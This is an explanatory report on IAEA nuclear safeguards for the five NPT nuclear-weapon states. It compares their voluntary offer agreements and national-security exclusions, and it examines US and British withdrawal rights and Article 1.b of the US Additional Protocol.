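# National-security exclusions in the nuclear-weapon states' safeguards agreements

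## Nuclear inspection and the two classes of state

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states use nuclear material as they have promised. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The treaty does not require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five have voluntarily agreed to some inspection, but their agreements let them decide which facilities to open. The United States has gone further by reserving, in writing, the right to keep inspectors from anything it judges to be of direct national-security significance. These voluntary agreements take most of their procedures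 from the compulsory system.

### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953. Its two jobs, which conflict slightly, are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that nobody turns the results into weapons. A Board of Governors from 35 member states oversees the work and can report to the UN Security Council any state that breaks its safeguards agreement. The inspectorate is small. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the Agency had about 270 inspectors and spent about 148 million euros on verification in 2020, when the New York City police had a budget of more than 5 billion dollars. The IAEA reports that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations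 in 190 states.

Inspectors count material because it is the hard part of a bomb to obtain, and because the civil and military kinds overlap. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for ordinary power reactors, and to over 90 per cent for compact weapons. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), going from 0.7 to 13.5 per cent takes as much work as going from 13.5 to 90, so a state with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done much of the work of producing weapons material. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside every uranium-fuelled reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the spent fuel. A simple plutonium device needs perhaps 5 to 8 kilograms.

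Safeguards therefore work much like an audit. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the Agency, dividing its facilities into "material balance areas", zones small enough that operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator stops and takes a physical inventory, and inspectors check it with measurements of their own. The figure they want is the "material unaccounted for":

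material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts and production − shipments and losses) − closing inventory as measured

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 20 and ships out 30. The books show 90. If the measured stock is 89.7, then 0.3 kilograms are unaccounted for, which may be due to theft or only to imperfect scales and assays. The Agency therefore states the limits of accuracy with its result for each area. The uncertainty is slight in a store of sealed containers, but in a plant that dissolved and processed eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measuring error of 0.1 per cent would come to 8 kilograms, about enough for a bomb.

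Inspectors cannot stay with the material all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, though it cannot stop them from doing so. If nobody has, the earlier measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to restore once lost. Iran is the current example. After the military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not return to the damaged facilities. By the end of July, the Agency was reminding Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium, which the Agency aims to make within a month, was overdue (IAEA, 2026). Almost a year later, the Agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*).

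### The treaty's two classes

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States (which first tested in 1945), Russia (1949, as the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test can change its class. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested.

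In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article VI requires both classes to pursue negotiations "in good faith" towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. It sets no deadline, but in a 1996 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice unanimously read it as a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as to hold them.

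Article III of the NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The safeguards are meant to verify that the state keeps its obligations under the treaty, so that nuclear energy is not diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that moved plutonium from a power station to a bomb would break Article II, and an inspector who found the plutonium missing would have evidence of the breach. The same move by a nuclear-weapon state would not break the treaty. Nuclear-weapon states made promises about transfers and disarmament in Articles I and VI, but the NPT provides no inspection of either. Article III applies to them only as suppliers, since no party may export nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply to it there. Many governments have called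 the arrangement discriminatory, but it does have a logic, because the treaty attaches inspection to the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which only the non-nuclear-weapon states made.

### The comprehensive safeguards agreement

Article III leaves the detail to an agreement between each state and the Agency. The Agency's Board approved a model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, in the early 1970s, and 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on it in force in 2024. The model text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), begins with the state's undertaking that safeguards will cover all "source or special fissionable material" in every peaceful nuclear activity on its territory or under its control. "Source" material is, roughly, natural or depleted uranium and thorium,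 and "special fissionable" material is plutonium and enriched uranium. The sole purpose of the safeguards is to verify that none of this material goes to nuclear explosives.

A later paragraph turns this into a practical goal for inspectors, which is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Both phrases are quantified. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The closer the material is to being usable in a weapon, the sooner inspectors should detect a loss.

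| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month (3 months if irradiated) |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month (3 months if irradiated) |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes natural, or 20 tonnes depleted | 12 months |

Much of the rest of the model protects the inspected state. Routine inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants and sealed stores that hold the more dangerous materials, and a week elsewhere, although the Agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can refuse individual inspectors and have those it accepts escorted. A reactor's annual inspection allowance is one sixth of a "man-year", or fifty inspector-days by the model's definition.

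Even a non-nuclear-weapon state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion. It must assure the Agency that the material will not go into weapons and keep the Agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The state does not have to get the Agency's approval for the military activity or share classified information about it.

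Despite these protections, one provision strongly favours the Agency. The Board can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, without having to prove that the state diverted anything. A state under a comprehensive agreement therefore cannot avoid being reported by withholding information from inspectors.

### Iraq, completeness and the Additional Protocol

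This kind of audit can confirm that a declaration is correct without showing that it is complete. Suppose a state declares one store with four drums of plutonium, each containing 10 kilograms. Inspectors weigh the drums, test samples and find 40 kilograms, as declared. If the state has a fifth drum in an undeclared building elsewhere in the country, every entry in the declaration is still true, but the declaration is incomplete. Inspectors could not discover the fifth drum by weighing the other four, however often they did so.

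Iraq hid an extensive nuclear weapons programme for years while it was a party to the NPT with a safeguards agreement in force. Inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and according to the Arms Control Association, Iraq exploited the Agency's practice of confining its work to declared facilities and materials. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them powers that no safeguards agreement contained, including access at short notice to suspected sites. In North Korea in 1992, the Agency's ordinary measurements did not match the country's first declaration, and the Agency concluded that North Korea was hiding an unknown quantity of plutonium. Accountancy can therefore sometimes expose an incomplete declaration, but only if the hidden activity has left traces in the declared one, which it had not done in Iraq.

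The model agreement had never limited the Agency's duty to declared material, since the undertaking covers "all" material, but inspectors lacked information and access. In 1993 the Agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it was meant to take. The Board confirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and the Agency introduced the measures it could take under its existing powers, including environmental sampling and satellite images. Some member states objected that the remaining proposals went beyond what they had signed. Those proposals became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), a separate instrument that a state accepts in addition to its safeguards agreement.

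The protocol first widens what a state must declare. The state must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where it involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. It must also declare certain kinds of manufacturing, such as making rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges. The idea is that a secret programme needs people, parts and buildings as well as uranium, and it is harder to keep a false account consistent when it has to cover all of them.

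Inspectors can then check the account through "complementary access", visits to places outside routine inspection. They may ask to visit any place on a nuclear site, normally at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They may also wipe surfaces or collect soil, water and vegetation, because nuclear work leaves traces that laboratories can detect. At a place the state has not declared, the Agency must begin by taking only these environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors if the samples do not resolve its question. A state that cannot provide access there must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency nearby or by other means. These terms are narrower than the Arms Control Association's description of them as authority to visit any facility, declared or not. A state may also ask for managed access, which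 restricts inspectors to protect sensitive information but must still let them do what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

The protocol is voluntary, but 144 states had it in force at the end of 2025, and the European Union regards it, together with a comprehensive agreement, as the current standard of verification under the NPT. Even with both in place, it takes a long time to establish that a state has declared everything. Of the 137 states that had both in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

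### A state that may have the bomb

If a state with a comprehensive agreement accepts the protocol, it must accept all of it. When the Board adopted the protocol, it asked each nuclear-weapon state to identify the measures that could contribute to non-proliferation or to efficiency in its own case, and to negotiate a protocol based on those measures. All five have since brought one into force. China was the first, in 2002, and the United Kingdom was the most recent, at the end of 2020, when a new protocol replaced an earlier one.

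It is not obvious what such a protocol, or the voluntary agreement beneath it, is for in a state that may lawfully have nuclear weapons. The safeguards system exists to detect the making of such weapons, which these five states are free to do and have done many times. Suppose inspectors found that 8 kilograms of plutonium missing from a civil store in Japan had gone into a warhead. Japan would have broken Article II, and the Board would have a case to take to the Security Council. If the same plutonium went from a civil store in the United States into an American warhead, the United States might have broken its voluntary agreement, but not the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons, which does not apply to it. Checking that a state has declared all its material raises the same problem. Undeclared plutonium is evidence of a violation in a non-nuclear-weapon state, but it is expected in France.

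## How a voluntary offer works and who chooses the facilities

In a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state lists facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. These agreements grew out of the NPT negotiations, when industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected on commercial grounds that only they would have inspectors in their power stations and fuel factories. The United States and the United Kingdom responded with the first voluntary offers, saying they would open their own civil industries too.

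### The offer of December 1967

Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany, worried that inspectors might interfere with the efficient running of their plants and might learn trade secrets from the records and equipment they saw. American competitors would face neither risk. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department edition of the agreement with a short history, negotiators tried and failed to find NPT provisions for safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the NPT.

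On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the NPT, the IAEA could inspect American nuclear activities too, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The British government made a similar offer two days later. Both offers helped to win over the main industrial states, and the West German and Japanese governments publicly stressed their importance. The French ambassador said that France would not sign the NPT or accept IAEA safeguards on its own facilities, but did not mind if other nuclear-weapon states accepted them, according to the summary of a telegram in NonPro Archive's *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023).

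The offers soon raised a problem of cost. Nearly 50 governments took part in the committee that drafted the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, and they recognised that the United States and the United Kingdom had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting all the American and British facilities would have doubled the Agency's safeguards budget. Australia and several other countries therefore proposed full inspections only at those that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. The governments that had complained loudest evidently cared much more about inspecting the plants that competed with their own than about inspecting the rest.

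The preamble to the American agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/288, says the United States made its offer to encourage countries to join the NPT, by showing those without nuclear weapons that inspection would not put them "at a commercial disadvantage". The next paragraph says the agreement's purpose must therefore "differ necessarily" from that of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Another adds that the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than this purpose requires. None of these paragraphs concerns preventing the United States from using its nuclear material in weapons.

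Inspection could put firms at a commercial disadvantage by damaging their business or by imposing costs that their rivals avoid. Inspecting a sample of American plants can ease the fear of damage, because if American firms admit the same inspectors and keep competing, Japanese firms can expect to do so too. It does much less to equalize costs, because Japan has to put all its civil plants under safeguards while most American plants are never inspected.

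### The list and the selection

The United States signed its agreement in November 1977. The Senate approved it unanimously, and it took effect in December 1980. In Article 1 the United States undertakes to permit safeguards on all nuclear material in all facilities on its territory, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". This exclusion is broader than the one Johnson had described, because it covers whole facilities associated with such activities rather than just the activities themselves. A factory that made fuel for both power stations and naval submarines could therefore be closed to inspectors entirely, including the part that did civil work.

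The agreement does not define "direct national security significance". The word "direct" presumably rules out remote connections, such as a power station that happens to supply electricity to an army base. In practice only the US government applies the test. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the United States as having "sole authority" to decide which facilities are eligible. (The same phrase reappears, with a different job to do, in Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol.)

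Under Article 1(b), the United States applies the exclusion by giving the Agency a list of eligible facilities, those with no national-security associations. It may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The candidates are plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Department of Energy sites. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the government reviews each one for national-security associations before listing it. The first list, in December 1980, had more than 200 entries.

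Under Article 2, the Agency then chooses the facilities on the current list where it wants to apply safeguards, and the United States cannot veto its choice. The Agency can later drop a facility and pick another. Its main constraint is again commercial, since it must take account of the United States' duty not to discriminate between "commercial firms similarly situated". If it kept inspecting one fuel manufacturer and ignored the others, that firm would have the same kind of grievance that Japan had in 1967. The United States may also ask for consultations if it thinks that inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities.

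A protocol attached to the agreement lets the Agency choose any or all of the remaining eligible facilities for a lighter set of requirements. These facilities must supply design information, keep records and report on their material. Inspectors may check the design information on site, but they make no routine inspections. The protocol was a compromise. Australia and others had wanted every eligible facility to bear some of the burden, for example by keeping accounts for the Agency and sending it reports, but the Agency feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff.

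The early selections suited the commercial purpose. In 1981 the Agency chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full safeguards, and it replaced them with others about every two years until 1988. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant making fuel for American power reactors under either the agreement or the protocol. It also selected a gas centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where inspectors had limited unannounced access to the centrifuge halls. Enrichment is a competitive international business with valuable secrets, so inspecting this plant was a stronger demonstration than inspecting another reactor would have been. But the sample has stayed small. By the NRC's count in December 2020, the Agency had inspected twelve of the more than 250 licensed facilities listed over the years.

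Article 3(c) requires inspectors to use the same procedures as on similar material in similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states, because inspecting American firms less strictly would have undermined the demonstration. Much of the text comes from the model comprehensive agreement, including the provisions on material balance areas, strategic points, escorts and the annual allowance of inspection days.

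### Removal, withdrawal and the changed objective

The United States may remove a facility from the list at any time under Article 34. If the Agency is applying safeguards there, the United States must give notice of the facility, the removal date, and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. It should give this notice in advance except "in exceptional circumstances", which the article does not list. The article also does not require a reason. Safeguards end at the time the United States specifies. If the Agency has not selected the listed facility, the notice needs to include only the facility's name and the removal date.

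A state can remove a facility from its list for reasons unrelated to weapons. The Department of Energy cancelled the Portsmouth centrifuge project in June 1985, and the United States took the plant off the list once the nuclear material was gone. A removal for military reasons would follow the same procedure, and the Agency would have no more say in it than it did at Portsmouth.

The United States can also withdraw nuclear material from a selected facility while leaving the facility on the list. Article 12 allows it to send the material to a place in the United States that is not on the list, provided it notifies the Agency beforehand. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn, and the agreement does not limit what the United States may then do with it. Unlike the clause on removing facilities, Article 12 makes no exception to its notice requirement for exceptional circumstances.

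These rights required a different objective for inspection. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors aim for timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons. Article 28 of the American agreement replaces "diversion" with "withdrawal, other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Inspectors take the same kinds of measurements in Ohio as in Japan, but in Ohio they are checking whether material has been withdrawn without following the agreement's procedures, rather than whether it has gone missing from peaceful use.

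In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. It then did so with highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The initiative was meant to show that dismantling weapons was irreversible, which is hard to reconcile with the right of withdrawal. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation notes that the inspections rest wholly or partly on INFCIRC/288, under which the United States could take the material back after notifying the Agency. Safeguards would at least reveal such a reversal.

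### One batch of uranium

Suppose a commercial fuel factory in the United States holds two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. The batch contains 80 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. The uranium came from the United States, and no foreign supplier has attached conditions to its use.

While the government is deciding whether to list the factory, the agreement gives the Agency no information about the batch. If the government leaves the factory off because it also works for the navy, the Agency gets no explanation. The Agency may ask for consultations, which either party can request on any question of interpretation, but it has no right to inspect the factory to check the answer. If the factory is listed, the Agency learns that it is eligible for safeguards but still has no inventory of what is inside.

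The Agency now selects the factory, and the government cannot refuse, although it may point out that a competitor in the same position has not been selected. Within thirty days of the end of the month of selection, the United States must send an initial report on all the nuclear material in the factory. It must also describe the layout, the flow of material and the accounting procedures, although it can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive design information on American premises. The Agency then adds the material to its inventory, and inspectors may come to verify the report even before the two sides agree on detailed arrangements for the site.

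From this point inspectors treat the factory as they would treat one in Japan. They visit, usually with a week's notice and occasionally with none, to compare the factory's records with the reports, measure the uranium and obtain duplicate samples. The Agency can then say how much uranium the batch contains and where it is, within the limits of its measurements. The Agency is also best able to object at this stage, because it can ask for clarification of any report. If the American explanations are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed places and records. The United States must agree to that extra access, but the Agency can take a refusal to the Board or to arbitration.

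The government then decides to move the batch to a weapons site, perhaps as feed for a military enrichment plant. It notifies the Agency in advance, and a lorry takes the uranium away. Article 12 does not require the government to name the site or give a purpose. The Agency can infer only that the material is going somewhere in the country that is not on the eligible list, because no other transfer requires this kind of notice. The Agency cannot delay the lorry, follow it or demand the uranium back. At the next inventory, inspectors can confirm that two tonnes left the factory, as the notice said. If they find four tonnes missing, they have evidence of a breach, but only for the two tonnes the notice did not cover.

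A notice sent before the lorry left makes the whole transaction lawful, which no notice could have done for a Japanese factory.

### What the Board can do, and how the agreement ends

The Board of Governors has weaker powers over the United States than the model agreement provides. Under the model, the Board can act when the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Under Article 18 of INFCIRC/288, it must determine that there has been "non-compliance with this Agreement". The difference may be small in practice, since a government that shut inspectors out of a selected plant would normally be in breach. It would matter more if the United States had done everything the agreement required but the measurements were ambiguous. The Board could not then act under Article 18, even though the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

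Once the Board has found non-compliance, it may call on the United States to put matters right. If the United States does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may report the non-compliance to the Security Council and take other measures allowed by the Agency's statute. It must first give the United States "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. All five nuclear-weapon states are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto its enforcement measures, so a report would mainly embarrass the state concerned.

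Arbitration looks more promising on paper, but the Agency would have a poor chance of winning a case about an excluded factory. Either side may take a dispute about the agreement's interpretation or application to a three-member tribunal, whose decisions bind both. The text exempts the Board's findings of non-compliance from arbitration but does not expressly exempt the national-security exclusion, so the Agency might argue that a factory the government had left off the list had no direct national-security significance. However, the United States may change the list as it deems appropriate, and the Agency would know little about what happened in the factory.

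The agreement lasts as long as the United States is a party to the NPT, with one exception. Either the United States or the Agency may ask to modify it so that it continues to serve its original purpose, and if they cannot agree on the changes, either may end it on six months' notice. In principle, the Agency could therefore end an agreement that was no longer useful.

### Five agreements with different limits

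All five nuclear-weapon states let the Agency choose among the facilities or material they offer. They differ in how much they offer and in whether they need a reason to exclude something.

| State | In force | What the state offers | Reason needed for an exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities outside the exclusion | Association with activities of "direct national security significance" |
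| United Kingdom | 1978, new agreement 2020 | All nuclear material in facilities or parts of them, outside the exclusion | "National security reasons only" |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | None |
| Russia | 1985, as the Soviet Union | "Some" peaceful facilities, which the state designates | None |
| China | 1989 | "Some" civilian installations, in its 1985 offer | None needed for an offer of "some" |

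The British agreement was the first to take effect, on 14 August 1978 (*BREXATOM*, 2019). The third party was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own inspectorate for civil nuclear material. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it needed a new agreement with the Agency alone. The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021) came into force at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, as the old one ended. It kept the commercial rationale and the exclusion "for national security reasons only".

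The British exclusion is looser than the American one in that the security reason does not have to be "direct", but it is tighter in other respects. The United Kingdom may delete a facility from its list only "for national security reasons", whereas the United States may do so as it sees fit. The United Kingdom can also exclude part of a facility and leave the rest open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the Agency accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, according to its *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. An American facility sends comparable reports only if the Agency selects it. The Board can act against the United Kingdom, as it can against a non-nuclear-weapon state, if the Agency is "not able to verify" that safeguarded material has stayed in civil use.

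France's agreement, published by the IAEA as *Accord entre la France, la Communauté Européenne de l'Energie Atomique et l'Agence* (1981), covers material that France designates, and France may remove facilities from the list at any time if it gives notice. The agreement has no national-security test, because France never promised to offer everything outside a national-security exclusion. The preamble does not mention commercial disadvantage either. The government gave parliament a different reason for the agreement in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France, la Communauté* (1980). Some exporters of nuclear material demanded international controls from all their customers, including those with nuclear weapons, and France needed a legal instrument for such imports. The government would remain the sole judge of whether to import on these terms. The agreement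 would not restrict material free of peaceful-use commitments, and would protect defence information.

A supplier's conditions can therefore restrict a nuclear-weapon state more than its voluntary offer does. The American agreement also takes account of such outside commitments. While it is in force, the parties are to suspend safeguards under other agreements in the United States, but the material under safeguards must at least equal, in amount and composition, what those agreements would have covered. In 1981 the Agency selected a disused research reactor that held stored plutonium, in part to meet an existing obligation covering two kilograms of plutonium.

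French civil plants are also subject to safeguards by Euratom, which has its own accounts, inspections and sanctions. Euratom may inspect a French plant that the IAEA has not selected, so the IAEA's short list understates how much outside checking takes place. The United Kingdom gave up Euratom inspection when it left Euratom.

The Soviet agreement commits the state to less than the other three described here. In the IAEA's *Agreement between the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1985), the Soviet Union describes its offer as "an act of good will" covering "some of its peaceful nuclear facilities", namely several power stations and research reactors. Russia has inherited the agreement. The state designates the facilities and may change the list as it sees fit. In exceptional circumstances it can withdraw material without advance notice and can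 also remove a whole facility. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. The agreement is stricter than the American one in one respect, because the Board can act when the Agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no unauthorised withdrawal.

China made its offer last. In 1985 its delegate told the Agency's annual conference that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards at an appropriate time, without saying which, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China and the Agency signed an agreement in September 1988, and it took effect a year later, according to the IAEA's *Acuerdo entre la República Popular de China y el Organismo Internacional* (1989). The peace organisation Hiroshima for Peace considers the Agency's safeguards more limited in China and Russia than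 in the other three nuclear-weapon states.

The Soviet and French texts are franker than the American and British ones in one way, because a state that offers "some" facilities does not have to claim that every other facility has a military connection. The American and British promises are stricter. Under them, a state should leave out a facility only for security reasons, but an outsider usually cannot tell whether it has done so.

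### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Calling these agreements "voluntary" can mean that a state was free to enter, that it chose what to include, or that it can withdraw what it offered. All five states were free to enter, but the agreements became binding once they did. The United States, for example, cannot turn inspectors away from a selected factory on the ground that its agreement was voluntary.

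The states differ much more in how freely they can choose what to place under safeguards. Russia decides which facilities to designate, and France decides which material. The United States and the United Kingdom have promised to include everything outside a security exclusion, though each judges for itself what the exclusion covers. A state may also be able to withdraw a batch of material, remove a facility or end the whole agreement, under differing conditions. The United States can withdraw its two tonnes of uranium by giving notice, but to end the agreement it must consult the Agency and wait six months.

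A state can have some of these freedoms without the others. A non-nuclear-weapon state may refuse the Additional Protocol but cannot accept only part of it. In three states outside the NPT, the Agency applies item-specific agreements. According to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*, these cover only the material, facilities and other items they specify, and the state undertakes not to use any of them for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose. Such a state limits what is inspected but has no right to move the inspected material into its weapons programme. The nuclear-weapon states could have accepted the same restriction on the facilities they chose to offer and still kept inspectors out of their weapons plants.

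### British withdrawals for national security

Since 2000 the British government has undertaken to publish its withdrawals from safeguards every year. For a long time before that, it said little about them. In June 1989 an energy minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that some material had left safeguards temporarily, for processing in plants outside the system, and some permanently. He said it would not be "in the public interest" to reveal details of the permanent withdrawals (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 June 1989 vol 154 c484W*). The government gave more detail about plutonium in 1994, when a minister said that all 70 withdrawals notified since May 1979 were either small samples or parts of temporary exchanges with no net transfer out of safeguards (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 February 1994 vol 236 c617W*).

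By July 1998 the total for all materials had reached 591 notifications. Most concerned material that was later returned, or permanent transfers to defence sites of small samples and of depleted uranium for shielding. The number of notices is a poor guide to their military importance, since a few milligrams for a laboratory require a notice just as a tonne would. In the same answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 July 1998 vol 317 cc357-8W*, 1998), the government adopted a new policy of limiting future withdrawals to small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives.

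Much more material was entering safeguards at the time than leaving. In July and August 1998 the United Kingdom brought about 4.1 tonnes of surplus defence plutonium and 9,000 tonnes of uranium into safeguards, as a minister reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 March 2000 vol 346 cc104-5W* (2000). The plutonium alone came to more than 500 significant quantities. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 July 2000 vol 354 c1094W* (2000) records a promise of annual figures on withdrawals, along with a paper on past withdrawals by year, material and quantity.

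Recent withdrawals have been small. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)* lists 26 notifications involving 408 kilograms of depleted uranium, about 2 per cent of a significant quantity. The uranium was part of shielded containers, which defence establishments borrowed while replacing spent radioactive sources. Another 5 grams of uranium, and less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium, went for analysis. No enriched uranium left safeguards. ONR says defence laboratories have to obtain the samples from civil suppliers because no facility outside safeguards holds such materials in the necessary quantities and forms. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2024 (from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2024)* shows a similar pattern, with 586 kilograms of depleted uranium. Highly enriched uranium is sometimes withdrawn too. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2018 (from 1 January 2018 to 31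 December 2018)* includes 1.6 grams for radiation detectors.

These figures do not necessarily conflict with an IAEA statement, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, that there were no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British notices cover all material within the scope of the agreement, while the IAEA statement covers only facilities the Agency had selected. The quoted sentence does not list China, which suggests, but does not prove, that material had been withdrawn from a selected facility there.

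The British government publishes the record of its own withdrawals, but the Agency receives advance notice of withdrawals and could tell if the published totals left something out. Because of its duty of confidentiality, the Agency could raise the omission only with the Board. Britain's policy is to withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, but Article 14 of the current agreement sets no such limit. A future government could drop the policy and withdraw plutonium for weapons, as long as it cited national security and notified the Agency first.

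## The national-security exclusion in the United States Additional Protocol

An Additional Protocol covers much more than the facilities on a state's eligible list, so the nuclear-weapon states had more to protect when they negotiated theirs. The United States kept every article of the model text and added a national-security exclusion to Article 1, while the other four states cut or narrowed articles. The US protocol, INFCIRC/288/Add.1, came into force on 6 January 2009.

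### The words of Article 1

*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) quotes Article 1.b, which requires the United States to apply the protocol and to let the Agency apply it. The only exception is for cases in which applying the protocol would let the Agency reach activities of "direct national security significance", or information or places associated with them. Article 1.c adds "the right to use managed access in connection with" these activities, locations and information, so the United States may also let inspectors in and restrict what they see.

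The voluntary offer agreement has the same test of direct national-security significance, but it excludes whole facilities by keeping them off the eligible list. The United States can apply the protocol's exclusion more precisely, to one room, one line of a declaration or one technique, such as wiping a bench for traces of uranium, and leave the rest of a building open. The protocol's exclusion also covers much more, because it extends to information and to places without any nuclear material. An exclusion limited to nuclear facilities would have protected little, since the protocol requires descriptions of research and manufacturing.

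### Who decides what is significant

Read literally, Article 1.b sets an objective test of whether applying the protocol would give inspectors access to a protected activity. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report that recommended ratification, instead describes the clause as letting the United States exclude whatever it decides, at its sole discretion, would give such access.

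The main source for that reading is a letter of 30 April 2002 from Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, to its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei. Brill wrote that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of Articles 1.b and 1.c, and that its decisions to use them were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party". Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of the American weapons complex, told the committee in January 2004 that the IAEA had no right even to question an exclusion.

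The IAEA did not reply to the letter, and committee staff who asked its officials in Washington and Vienna found no sign of an objection. A letter that one party sends four years after signature does not amend a treaty, so the Agency could in principle still argue that a particular exclusion failed the test in Article 1.b. It could presumably take the dispute to arbitration, because the protocol carries over the compatible provisions of the voluntary offer agreement. But the Agency knew before the protocol took effect how the United States read the clause and did not object, and it would have to argue about an activity it had never seen.

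Brill's letter set out several other expectations. The United States would still have nuclear material and activities that it did not declare, some of them at places in its civil nuclear programme. Inspectors were to judge any question about the completeness of an American declaration strictly within civil activities. The United States expected the Agency to seek access only where this would help it inspect non-nuclear-weapon states better. The United States would declare only those unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration.

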